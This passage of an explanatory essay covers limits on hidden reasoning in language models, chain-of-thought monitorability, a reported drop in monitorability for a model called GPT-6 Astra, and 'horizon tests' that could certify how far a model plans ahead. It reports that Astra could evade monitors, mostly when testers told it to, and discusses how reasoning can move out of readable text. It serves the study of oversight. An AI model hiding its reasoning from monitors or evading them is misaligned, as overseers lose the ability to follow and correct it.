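The depth grows so slowly because hidden information can move to later tokens only while moving up through the layers. A standard transformer could therefore hold an intention in its activations for thousands of words, but could not develop it through thousands of successive steps without writing them out. Some newer designs relax this limit by feeding hidden states back into the model in place of words. With 1,000 such steps, the invented model would have a depth of nearly 5 million. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in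 ordinary text exceeds 17,000.

Developers can calculate the depth before they train a model, so it stays the same even if reinforcement learning makes the written reasoning unreadable or teaches the model to plan more. The depth limits how much hidden reasoning is possible but does not measure how much takes place.

GPT-6 Astra is a practical example of this concern. Its model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors, mostly when testers told it to, but saw no sign that it hid reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper architecture may have contributed to the decrease,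 but they call the cause unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Hidden reasoning can sometimes be monitored. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell when models that reason in hidden states had relied on a hint. Monitors trained on text translations of the hidden steps did as well on maths problems as monitors that read ordinary written reasoning, but not as well on question answering.

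### What a horizon test could certify

A horizon test can support a narrow claim about a system, as Jacopin's copying test did for rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. A developer could similarly certify that, for one model and one kind of text, changing the activations more than five words before a choice almost never alters the choice. The developer would need to put a number on "almost never". If a test of 1,260 lines finds no altered choices, the true rate could still, by a standard approximation at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/1,260, or 0.24%.

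The certificate would not apply to other tasks. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan case by case, depending on how common a case is and how much it affects the training loss. Gemma-2-2B improvised its rhyme for the carrot line but planned parts of some computer programs. Developers would also have to repeat the test after each round of training. A planning horizon that grew during fine-tuning would be a useful warning even if nobody knew what the model was planning.

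A horizon test cannot show that a system has only human abilities, since a model could find a very hard answer in one pass and write it as a single word. It also cannot show that a system is the kind of predictor Hubinger and colleagues want. They assume that the model makes each output the best available prediction and never picks early words to make later ones easier to predict. A model that did pick words this way could also have "accountant" active before it writes "an". Comparing the model's choices with people's would be more informative. If people continue a set of openings with "an" 30% of the time, a good predictor should do so about as often. A system favouring sentences that are easy to continue might write "an" less often, although a weak predictor might too.

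Conjecture's design would itself provide part of the limit on planning. If the components exchange only readable text, one component's hidden activations never reach the next, so a plan can pass between them only in the words. A horizon test would then only need to cover the text that a single component writes. If a component explains a decision before stating it, a developer could use the same steering test as for multiple-choice explanations. If the component had settled the decision before explaining it, a person checking the explanation would be reading an argument written to fit that decision.
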